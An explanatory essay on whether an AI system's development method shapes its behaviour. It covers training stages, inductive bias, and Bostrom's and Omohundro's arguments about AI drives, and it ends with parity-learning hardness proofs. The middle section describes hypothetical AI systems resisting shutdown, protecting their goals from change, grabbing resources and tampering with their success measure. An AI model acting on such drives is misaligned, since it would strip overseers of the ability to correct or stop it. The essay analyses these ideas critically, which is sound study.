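# Does the way an AI is developed matter to how the finished system behaves?

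## The argument and the terms it uses

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a structure for the network, collect examples, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the network performs well on those examples. Developers make different choices at each of these steps, but their systems still look much alike from the outside, in that they hold conversations, write computer code and pass the same examinations.

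A regulator, a customer or the developer itself often knows a fair amount about how a system came about, and much less about what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Whether the first kind of knowledge helps with the second is therefore a practical question. One argument for ignoring a system's history runs as follows:

1. How a finished AI system behaves depends on what the system now is and on the inputs it receives. Its past has no further influence.
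2. More than one development method can produce the same finished system.
3. Therefore the method of development places no constraint on how the finished system behaves.

The two premises are sound, but the conclusion does not follow, because the development method still determines which systems a developer can end up with and how likely each one is.

A *development method* is everything that produces a system: its architecture (the plan of the network's units and connections), the training data and their order, the learning algorithm, the random seed and the choices people make during development. The *end system* is the finished AI, which for a neural network means its architecture and weights. *Behaviour* is what the end system does on every input it could receive, including those nobody has tested. The *reachable set* of a method is all the end systems it can produce with realistic time,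 data and computing power.

### How developers make a language model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go through several stages of training. Before training begins, developers choose the architecture and set the network's starting weights, normally to random numbers. The random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines these weights and often the order of the training data.

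Training then repeats one cycle a great many times. The network processes a batch of examples, the software computes a loss (a measure of how wrong the network's predictions were), and an optimiser changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. Some optimisers adjust each weight on its own, while others account for how changing one weight affects the rest.

In pretraining the examples are mostly text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a current case in unusual detail, because the Swiss project behind the Apertus models publishes its data, code and weights. The project's first models learned from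 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. For the new version, the team continued training from the finished weights and added images and audio to the data. The model with 8 billion weights trained on about 4 trillion further tokens, and the one with 70 billion trained on 2 trillion. The development method includes decisions about resources as well as technical choices such as the optimiser. For example, the team had planned twice as many tokens for the larger model but cut the number to free resources for its next project.

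Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as further next-token training on pairs of prompts and responses, so that the model learns to follow instructions. Preference training uses comparisons between a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then reward the language model for answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed program checks each answer and assigns the reward.

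Distillation is a cheaper technique in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

The order of these stages varies between developers. The recipe in *OLMo-Detect* starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained from scratch, also lists preference optimisation before reinforcement learning. The Apertus team put reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, then gave only the smaller model a final round of training towards a published charter of principles.

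### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The argument about development methods tends to run together four claims:

1. Identical systems behave identically, whatever their history.
2. For some systems, several methods can produce the same one (the many-routes claim).
3. Every method can produce every system.
4. Every method produces each system with the same probability.

Few people would dispute that identical systems behave identically. Everything a network retains from training is stored in its weights, so a copy with the same architecture and weights computes the same thing. The software around the network must also be the same. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, and the same weights behind a different filter would produce different responses for users. Language models also choose words partly at random, so two identical systems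 have the same probability of giving each answer but may still differ in a single conversation.

The many-routes claim is almost as safe. Anyone can download the Apertus weights and have the end system without training anything. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) give a less trivial case in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. A developer who wants most of a network's weights to be near zero can either rewrite each weight as a power of another number, or leave the model alone and change the optimiser so that small weights receive very small updates. According to the paper, the two methods can produce identical learning dynamics. But two independent training runs almost never end with exactly the same weights, so people who make the many-routes claim usually mean that different routes can lead to systems that behave alike.

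The conclusion requires much more than this. If "no constraint" means that a method rules nothing out, then every method must be able to produce every system. That is literally false, because a method that specifies a small network cannot produce a large one. It is doubtful even among networks of one design, because training may never find a suitable setting of the weights even if one exists. Pascanu and colleagues distinguish the functions an architecture can realise from the smaller set it can learn, which depends on the optimiser, the data and the rest of the training protocol. Their example is the recurrent network, an older design that reads its input step by step. In principle, such networks can carry out any computation that a computer can. But training follows an error signal that can fade to almost nothing in these networks, so they may be unable to learn some of those computations.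 In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, but grants that a real process of building one might not explore the full range of goals.

"No constraint" could also mean that knowing the method does not help predict the behaviour. In that case every method must produce each system with the same probability, not merely be able to produce it. A fair die and a loaded die can both land on any face, but if the loaded die lands on six half the time, knowing which die is being thrown helps predict the result.

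The conclusion could hold under a slightly weaker condition than equal probabilities for every system. Different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Two methods might therefore tend towards different weights and still produce the same spread of behaviour. Whether real methods do this is a question for experiment, and neither premise of the argument helps answer it.

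### Inductive bias

One reason to expect different methods to produce different behavior is that more than one solution can fit the training data. Suppose a network learns from three pairs: 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4, and 3 gives 6. Doubling fits these pairs, but so do infinitely many other functions, which can give different outputs for 10. The network's output for 10 therefore depends on the method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

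The same thing happens in working systems. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. They found underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. Models with equivalent scores performed differently on tests aimed at particular weaknesses, even when they differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed.

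Each part of a development method can contribute to the bias, including the starting weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports a result from McCoy and colleagues (2020), who prepared a network's starting weights by training on many related tasks. The network could then learn a new linguistic rule from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000.

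The choice of optimiser also matters. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and different optimisers can finish in different ones. Pascanu and colleagues explain that if the loss formed a simple bowl with a single lowest point, the optimiser would change only how fast training got there. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in forecasting financial series, the optimiser determined which function the network learned, even where the test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

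Simplicity can also act as a bias, and here there is a formula. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, take two regions of possible weights, U and V, around the solutions u and v. Let ℓ be a solution's average loss on n training examples and λ a measure of its complexity. Their equations give, apart from smaller terms,

log [P(U) / P(V)] ≈ n (ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n

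If both solutions fit equally well, the first term vanishes and their relative probability depends only on complexity. With 1,000 examples and a complexity gap of 1, the simpler region is about 1,000 times as probable. When there are few examples, the simpler region can be more probable even if it fits somewhat worse, which is a worry if the simple solution is not what the developers intended. The formula describes Bayesian inference, an idealised form of learning. Ordinary training does not always find the weights that Bayesian inference would rank highest, so the result is only a guide to what training may do.

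At least one leading AI developer, Anthropic, assumes that such effects matter. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants for its model Claude, Askell and Carlsmith write that training on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of itself. They imagine training Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might learn the rule, or it might learn the more general lesson that protecting itself matters more than the needs of the person it is talking to, since the training examples would fit both. Askell and Carlsmith present this as their current understanding and cite no experiment for it.

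### What the method adds to a test result

Probability notation makes the disagreement exact. Let w stand for the end system, m for the development method and b for some behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice in a situation that nobody tested. For a given w, the method adds nothing:

P(b | w, m) = P(b | w)

In words, the probability of the behaviour given both the system and its method equals the probability given the system alone. This is the claim about identical systems again. Before anyone knows what w does, however, the method is evidence:

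P(b | m) = Σ<sub>w</sub> P(b | w) P(w | m)

The probability that a method leads to a given behaviour is a sum over the end systems it might produce. Each system contributes the probability that it shows the behaviour multiplied by P(w | m), the probability that method m produces system w. The method affects the sum only through P(w | m). The reachable set is the set of systems for which P(w | m) is more than negligible. A method's inductive bias is its tendency to produce some of these systems rather than others that fit the data equally well. Researchers speak of path dependence when details of the training process change how the finished model behaves.

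The term m stands for partial knowledge of a development method: roughly what data and which algorithm the developer used. A full description would include the random seed, and on perfectly repeatable hardware it would determine a single end system, but outside observers rarely know that much.

Suppose method A produces a harmful system 1% of the time and method B 20% of the time. Suppose also that every system, harmful or not, passes the only available test, perhaps because the harm appears in situations the test leaves out. A pass then gives a buyer no information about whether a system is harmful, so the buyer should still put the chance of harm at 1% for a system from A and 20% for a system from B.

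A better test lowers both figures. Suppose that harmless systems always pass and that harmful ones pass only some of the time. The chance that a system is harmful after passing is then:

| How often harmful systems pass | System from method A | System from method B |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1% | 20% |
| Half the time | 0.5% | 11.1% |
| One time in ten | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

If both systems pass a test that catches nine in ten harmful systems, the one from B is still about 24 times as likely to be harmful as the one from A. These figures assume that harmful systems from A and B are equally likely to pass. That assumption would fail if a developer trained a model on the test questions, because the model could become more likely to pass without becoming less harmful.

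The method is irrelevant only in the bottom row, where the test answers the question. The original argument is right that complete knowledge of a system's behaviour would also make its method irrelevant. But having the weights does not provide that knowledge. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who says that the role of a parameter in learning machines of this type is not unique, so checking the parameters cannot show whether the learning followed the designer's intention. Existing tests do not provide complete knowledge either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests and how they perform in real use. Trying every input is impossible. Xu and colleagues give Apertus 1.5 a text vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and room for 262,144 tokens at a time, and the number of different texts of that length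 has more than 1.3 million digits.

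## Arguments from the range of possible minds

Knowing how an AI system was developed would not help predict its behaviour if all methods led to much the same behaviour, or if behaviour varied enormously but with the same odds whatever the method. Writers on advanced AI have defended claims close to each of these possibilities. They reason about what intelligent systems in general could be like, and mostly leave aside how anyone would build one.

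### Drives in systems "of any design"

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would share a few tendencies, which he called drives. Unless its designers explicitly counteracted these drives, such a system would try to improve itself, keep its goals from changing, protect itself from harm and acquire resources.

Omohundro illustrated the idea with a chess-playing robot in a March 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal did not matter to him, nor did whether the designers had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. A robot with the goal of winning chess games can't win any while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason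 to take more resources, which would help it win, and to keep its goal from being changed. To illustrate the last point, Omohundro described a book-loving system that acquires the goal of burning books, a disaster by its original standards.

The talk also explains why such systems would have consistent goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, spending money and gaining nothing. The expected utility theorem, a result from economics, shows that an agent is safe from such losses only if it behaves as though it gave every outcome a numerical score and maximised the score it expects on average. Omohundro thought markets and evolution both push agents towards this behaviour, since competitors exploit irrationality. But competitors exploit only the weaknesses they have found, while a system that could rewrite itself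 would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them in advance, if this did not take too many resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more cautious about this last step. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he pointed out that an agent may lose little by keeping inconsistent beliefs if it does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. It also saves the effort of correcting them.

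If Omohundro is right, the development method matters little for these behaviours, because almost any method that produces a sufficiently advanced system will lead to them. But the argument applies only to systems that can model how their actions affect the wider world, including themselves, and whether a system can do this depends on its architecture and training. Ordinary chess programs play far better than any human but do not resist shutdown, because they search only through board positions, which do not include the power switch. A faster computer would not change this. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) similarly objected that studies of superintelligence had typically imagined a mind that rationally pursues its goals, and proposed looking at how research and development actually produce AI systems.

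Omohundro himself gives design a large role when he discusses "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own measure of success. A chess robot will contain a counter of the games it has won. If its designers define its goal as maximising that counter, the robot can increase the number without playing. Changing the counter would not help a robot whose goal refers to actual games. Two teams building chess robots could therefore get very different behaviour because they defined the goal differently.

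### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (one an agent pursues for its own sake). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Since this skill can serve any end, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

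Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else full moral understanding requires. This is his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is morally right and then want to do it.

He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for complex goals, and a system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More important here, he notes in a footnote that the thesis implies most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but not that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice.

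The *instrumental convergence thesis*, Bostrom's version of Omohundro's drives, is that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include self-preservation, better technology and more resources. He allows for more exceptions than Omohundro does. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises, and an agent with equally powerful rivals might not find it worthwhile to gather more resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical.

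If a superintelligence could have almost any goal, it might seem impossible to predict what it would do. Bostrom disagreed and gave three grounds for prediction:

1. **Design competence.** If designers can make a system stably pursue the goal they choose, then knowing who they are and what they want helps to predict what it will do, even before it exists.
2. **Inheritance.** A digital copy of a human brain might keep that person's motivations, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.
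3. **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Even someone who knows almost nothing about a system's final goal can expect it to pursue aims that help with most goals.

Predictions based on design competence or inheritance depend on how the AI was developed. To rely on design competence, an observer must know something about the designers and how reliably their technique instils a goal. Inheritance applies only if the designers start from a human template. Predictions based on convergent reasons require the least knowledge of the method but are also the least detailed. According to Bostrom, an observer could predict a superintelligence's intermediate aims but not the specific actions it would take to achieve them.

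Today's language models do not fit the first two grounds neatly. Their developers do not write goals into the code, and the models are trained on human writing rather than copied from a scan of a brain. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed AI systems produced by learning or simulated evolution. He noted that the creators of such a system can influence how it turns out only through its starting state and the learning or evolutionary process. Evolution worried him most, because systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction would have no particular reason to defer to humans. He therefore expected the method to affect a system's values, even where its creators could not dictate them.

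### Armstrong's super-agent

Armstrong defends the claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, which is a narrower form of the orthogonality thesis. He excludes goals that are too complex for an agent to work with and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He informally defines an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions.

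He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. With a different reward, AIXI would pursue a different goal equally well. No computer could run AIXI, however, so it does not show that such agents can exist in the real world. Armstrong gets around this by making the impossible agent a designer:

1. Imagine a super-agent like AIXI that has goal G and unlimited computing power.
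2. Its task is to design and train an AI that could exist in the real world and would accomplish G.
3. The super-agent uses its vast intelligence to produce the most effective AI for G that real-world limits allow.
4. This AI can therefore exist, even though its designer cannot.

The last step is sound, because whether a design works does not depend on who thought of it. The third step is less certain. The super-agent will find the best possible AI for goal G, but nothing so far shows that this AI is highly intelligent. If G were incompatible with high intelligence in a real machine, the super-agent would have only poor designs to choose from. Armstrong claims only that the AI can exist if the super-agent can succeed.

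To show how hard it is to believe that the super-agent would fail, he extends the argument to "other ways of producing the AI". Someone who denies the thesis must hold that for some goal G:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
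4. A human society with ample resources could not achieve G itself, however motivated it was.
5. The same is true of any alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning would train a highly efficient intelligence to follow G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressures would produce such an intelligence.

Armstrong calls these claims extraordinarily strong and notes that the later ones all follow from the first. If no efficient AI with goal G can exist, then no designer, training scheme or evolutionary process can produce one. Producing one such AI by any method would disprove the first claim.

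But the reasoning does not work in reverse. An efficient AI with goal G could be possible even if reinforcement learning or evolution would never produce it. The super-agent can choose any design that the laws of physics permit, while real development methods can reach only some of those designs.

### Which goals could people build into an AI?

Armstrong then turns to the AIs that people could build, assuming they can build human-level AI at all, and considers particular methods. A digital copy of a person would have that person's goals, and human goals already vary enormously. Designers could use rewards to push a goal to an extreme, for example by rewarding a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. They could also introduce random errors into a program to change its goals, then use evolution to restore any intelligence it lost.

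Armstrong also describes a system that combines an AI that cares only about its own survival with a simple monitor that punishes or erases the AI if it fails to advance goal G. The AI therefore works on G to survive. By Armstrong's definition, the combined system has goal G, just like a system that pursues G for its own sake. But if the monitor broke, only the system that pursues G for its own sake would have a reason to continue. Armstrong expects that a humanlike AI would quickly adopt G as its own goal, and the difference might then disappear. Until then, an observer would need to know how the designers built the system to predict what it would do without the monitor.

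His concession that a real process might miss some goals concerns superintelligence, where he considers the thesis most vulnerable. People would have to create one through something like directed evolution or repeated self-improvement. He distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could fail:

- **Incompleteness:** there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have.
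- **Convergence:** all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of current human motivations.

Armstrong thinks Convergence is very unlikely. If it were true, then for the vast majority of goals, every attempt to build a superintelligence with that goal would have to fail, even if the builders knew about the problem and did everything they could to prevent it. He also asks why the failed attempts should all produce the same few goals, when accidents and faulty programming could just as well produce a wider range.

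A further argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. People could connect an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle about the consequences of each option and choose the one that best served G. Together, the two would form a superintelligent system with goal G. Anyone who denies that such a system could exist must therefore believe that nobody could build an Oracle.

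Armstrong says that his case against Convergence also counts against Incompleteness, but less strongly. He finds it more plausible that some types of goal are possible in theory but unreachable. This makes sense, because Convergence requires almost every goal to be unreachable, while Incompleteness requires this only for some categories. Incompleteness would still be enough to refute the orthogonality thesis for the superintelligences that people could build.

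Both counter-theses are about all human methods taken together. Even if people could reach every goal by some method, each method might reach only a few. Armstrong writes that, in practice, a specific team will build the first AIs with specific methods, which will probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. For designers, he sees the thesis mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

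### Goertzel's objections

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that arguments about what is possible in principle missed the point. In April 2012 he debated Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*. Goertzel proposed an *Interdependency Thesis*, which held that intelligence and final goals are "highly and subtly interdependent" in practice, so a system's level of intelligence affects how likely it is to have each goal. If someone tried to build a superintelligence that cared only about calculating pi, Goertzel expected it to end up with some "less idiotic" goal once it was connected to the real world.

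Goertzel gave little evidence for this, and pi was a poor example because, as a reader commented under the dialogue, people already happily spend their lives on mathematics such as pi. But he was right to ask what is likely as well as what is possible. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence devoted to pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That claim is about development methods, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it.

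The Interdependency Thesis does not by itself make the development method important, because intelligence could affect goals in the same way under every method. Goertzel's hopes for his own project, OpenCog, suggest that he thought the method mattered. He had a strong intuition, which he admitted he could not fully justify, that OpenCog could become a human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he had said that separating a system's goal from its methods of achieving it was very useful for his own work but limited as a way of understanding intelligence.

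Goertzel also objected to instrumental convergence. He accepted that some aims would help with a wide range of goals, but not that many agents would therefore pursue them. He thought that inference assumed a process similar to natural selection would create the agents, whereas careful engineering might create a different kind.

Muehlhauser answered that the ability to plan was enough, because intelligent systems work out how to achieve their final goals and so will pursue whatever intermediate aims help. He argued that a superhuman system would look for a way around any rules designers added to prevent this. Goertzel replied that "a wide range" of goals is much less than nearly all feasible goals. He also doubted that "optimising" would usefully describe what a superhuman mind does.

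Muehlhauser's answer succeeds against the narrow objection about natural selection, because a planner does not need an evolutionary history to recognise that it cannot reach its goal once it is shut down. However, the answer applies only if the development method produces a planner with a lasting final goal, and it does not show which methods do.

Counting possible goals is also different from estimating how likely a method is to produce them. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 possible goals would give an agent a reason to gather resources without limit. If a method produces one of the other 100 goals 99% of the time, at most 1% of its systems will have that reason. Bostrom's "wide range" does not provide the probabilities needed to predict what a particular method will produce.

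### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a research programme to address this missing step. A selection theorem would show what kinds of agent a selection process favours across a broad range of environments. Wentworth counts natural selection, economic competition and the training of machine-learning systems as selection processes. The expected utility theorem can serve as an example, because it describes how agents must behave if nobody can exploit them.

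This programme partly answers Goertzel. Developers of neural networks use a process that favours good performance, so assuming selection is reasonable for current AI. But the assumption is still necessary, because a selection theorem applies only to methods that meet its conditions, and a carefully engineered system might not be built by such a method.

A theorem about which agents perform best doesn't show that training will find those agents with limited data and time. When several systems perform equally well, selecting for performance doesn't determine which one training will produce, so an observer would still need to know about the method's inductive bias to predict which one.

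### Loosemore and Wilson on complex systems

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, argued that AI researchers could not safely assume that a system would behave as its design suggested. He made this case in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (2005), posted to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He used "complex systems" to mean systems of many simple, interacting parts whose overall behaviour shows patterns that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the parts. One of his examples was Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off depending on their neighbours. The rules are simple, but they produce shapes that move across the grid and even shapes that generate other shapes. Loosemore believed that nobody would ever find a formula that derives all of these shapes from the rules.

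Loosemore mainly criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, who favoured a Bayesian approach to AI, in which a system updates probabilities as it receives evidence. Loosemore argued that a system made of Bayesian parts might not reason in a Bayesian way as a whole, especially after it had learned from a real environment. Yudkowsky had said that he could use AIXI and infinite computing power to account for any subtlety Loosemore named. Loosemore compared this to the way astronomers defended the Earth-centred model of the planets by adding more and more circles. An approach that can explain anything with unlimited resources may still describe the wrong mechanism. Armstrong's super-agent also has unlimited resources, but he uses it only to show what can exist.

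Loosemore observed that systems with very different rules often show the same overall patterns. This resembles the many-routes claim, but he did not conclude that the rules were unimportant. *Loosemore's Proposal* (Wilson, 2005) quotes his plan for software that would let researchers create 100 designs with different local mechanisms, give them all the same data and compare their behaviour within a week. He also wanted to test different motivational systems in simple virtual worlds. These experiments would be useful only if the mechanisms affected behaviour. Loosemore published the argument in a 2007 paper, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*.

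Michael Wilson, who supported the Singularity Institute's work, objected in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005) that designers did not need to predict everything an AI would do, only to ensure that its goals stayed within certain limits. He agreed that people could build an AI through "emergence", given enough computing power, neuroscience or luck, but thought the result would very probably be hostile to human goals. He preferred designs whose goals people could verify, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether a practical design of this kind existed.

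Wilson also denied that the proposed experiments were new. Douglas Lenat had already tried hundreds of heuristics in his program Eurisko while looking for a system that worked. Wilson added that anyone who tested 100 designs a week would have to make them either very simple or very similar. His most serious concern was safety, and in another reply he warned that using trial and error to find a stable, friendly motivational system would "probably get everyone killed".

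Neither Loosemore nor Wilson established his case. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), Loosemore conceded that a full Bayesian AI might not be complex in his sense. Wilson described some of his claims as opinion, including that any superhuman AI would eventually reorganise itself on a rational basis. That claim is close to Omohundro's and, if true, would make the original development method less important.

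Current practice is closer to what Loosemore expected. Developers train large neural networks and then test them, because they cannot calculate a network's behaviour from its design. The comparisons by D'Amour and colleagues, in which some models differed only in their random seed, are a modest version of Loosemore's experiment. Wilson's worry about safety still applies, since testing a dangerous system can be dangerous. Despite their disagreement, both men thought the choice of method had important consequences.

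### From possible systems to a particular method

Armstrong's weakest version of the orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals extremely little. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the development method constrains them little. The first claim is about P(G | high intelligence), the probability that a system has goal G given only that it is highly intelligent, while the second is about P(G | high intelligence, m), the probability when the development method m is also known.

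Suppose there are ten equally common methods for building highly intelligent systems, and each method always produces the same goal, which no other method produces. Someone who knows only that a system is highly intelligent must give each goal a probability of 10%, but they can be certain of the goal once they learn which method was used.

An existence argument can refute the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, or a supposed proof that no system could have a certain goal. But it cannot show that a particular method will produce such a system, or how often. If a method has produced one system with goal G, it can produce systems with G. Many systems without G would suggest that the method rarely produces it, provided that people could reliably tell which goals the systems had. Without such examples, the only way to learn what a method can produce is to study the method itself.

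## Mathematical results on what a training method can reach

Mathematicians have studied particular training methods on tasks simple enough to analyse in full. For some of these tasks, they have proved that a small network can answer every input correctly, but that a standard training method would take impossibly long to reach such a network.

### What a network can represent

The best-known theorems about neural networks, called universal approximation theorems, prove that networks able to approximate a wide range of functions exist. In 1989, George Cybenko proved that a network with a single hidden layer (one row of units between the input and the output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer has enough units. Each unit in Cybenko's network responded to its input along an S-shaped curve. In 1991, Kurt Hornik showed that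 any continuous, bounded response would work, as long as it was not constant.

The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but they do not show how to find them. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) distinguish three possible obstacles: no network of reasonable size may be suitable, there may be too few examples to identify a suitable one, or training may fail to find it. The first two are rarely the problem, because a network of moderate size can compute any function that a computer can calculate quickly, and the number of examples needed grows only moderately with the size of the network. But finding the weights that best fit the data is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

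An architecture can still be too small for a task. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use components called attention heads to combine information from different parts of a text. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single layer with k heads can compute whether the sum of k bits is odd or even, but cannot do this for k + 1 bits. Neither greater numerical precision nor better training would overcome this limit. A failure is better evidence about the training method when the network is large enough for the task.

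### The parity problem

The standard example is learning parity. Each input is a row of d bits, and someone has secretly chosen a subset of the positions. The correct answer is "odd" if the bits in those positions add up to an odd number, and "even" otherwise. The learner sees random inputs with their answers and must then predict the answers for new inputs.

A small network can do this perfectly. Suppose the hidden subset has three positions, and let s be the number of ones in them. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Three such units are enough:

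answer = max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2)

As s goes from 0 to 3, the formula gives 0, 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means odd. Larger subsets need more units, but *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) shows that the number needed is at most one more than the number of positions in the subset.

Finding the hidden subset is also easy with the right algorithm. Take four bits and these examples:

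| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1100 | odd |
| 1110 | even |
| 0110 | odd |
| 0111 | odd |

The top two inputs differ only in the third bit and have different answers, so position 3 is in the subset. The bottom two differ only in the fourth bit and have the same answer, so position 4 is not. The input 0110 has ones in positions 2 and 3 and is odd, so position 2 is not in the subset either. Since 1100 is also odd, position 1 must be, and the hidden subset is positions 1 and 3.

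Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, does the same for any number of bits by treating each example as an equation about which positions count. Random examples sometimes repeat what earlier ones implied, so the method needs slightly more than d of them. With 50 bits and 60 random examples, the chance that more than one subset still fits is below 1 in 1,000. But the answers must be correct, and enough wrong ones can make the problem hard for any algorithm.

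Neural networks trained in the usual way do much worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with 10d hidden units, where d is the number of input bits. That is more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy fell as d increased, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

Abbe and Sandon tried a version with pictures made of 169 squares, each black or white. The network had to determine whether the number of black squares was odd. Training produced a network that fitted its 1,000 training pictures but computed the wrong function, so it did no better than chance on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed only slightly more than 169 pictures to find the right function, even without prior information about which squares affected the answer.

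### Why the gradient carries so little information

The software decides how to change the weights by computing a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss. The gradient helps only if it depends noticeably on which subset is correct.

For parity, the gradient hardly depends on which subset is hidden. A slight change to a single weight raises the network's output on some inputs and lowers it on others. With a squared loss, the hidden subset affects the gradient only through the correlation between this pattern of changes and the correct answers. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and a single pattern cannot correlate strongly with many of them. Its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most the average squared size of the changes. There are 2<sup>d</sup> possible subsets, so the average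 squared correlation is at most that size divided by 2<sup>d</sup>.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add this up over all the weights. Let Var(w) be the variance of the gradient across the possible subsets when the network has weights w, and let G(w) be a bound on how sensitive its output is to those weights. Then

Var(w) ≤ G(w)² / 2<sup>d</sup>

For 50 bits, 1/2<sup>d</sup> is about 9 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. The typical difference between the gradients for two subsets is roughly the square root of that times G(w), or about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> times G(w). Training normally estimates the gradient by averaging over N examples, and the random error in that average shrinks like 1/√N. Detecting such a small difference would therefore take roughly 10<sup>15</sup> examples, about as many as there are subsets to try.

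The bound applies to every architecture, so a wider or deeper network would not help. But it describes the average gradient at one setting of the weights, while a training run takes many steps. To cover a whole run, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume each gradient contains an error, which can be far smaller than a computer's rounding error. Under that assumption, a gradient-based method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

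The argument also requires that the developer not know the subset, because a developer who knew it could write down the right weights. Shoshani and Shamir point out that an algorithm that always returns one fixed function has trivially learned that function, so a proof that a given function is hard to learn must be about particular methods. They prove such a result for a standard method, which trains a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, starting from random weights drawn from a bell curve and using gradient descent with a little random noise. For any fixed parity over a large enough subset, including the parity of all the bits, this method takes exponentially many steps to make meaningful progress.

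### A network built to learn anything

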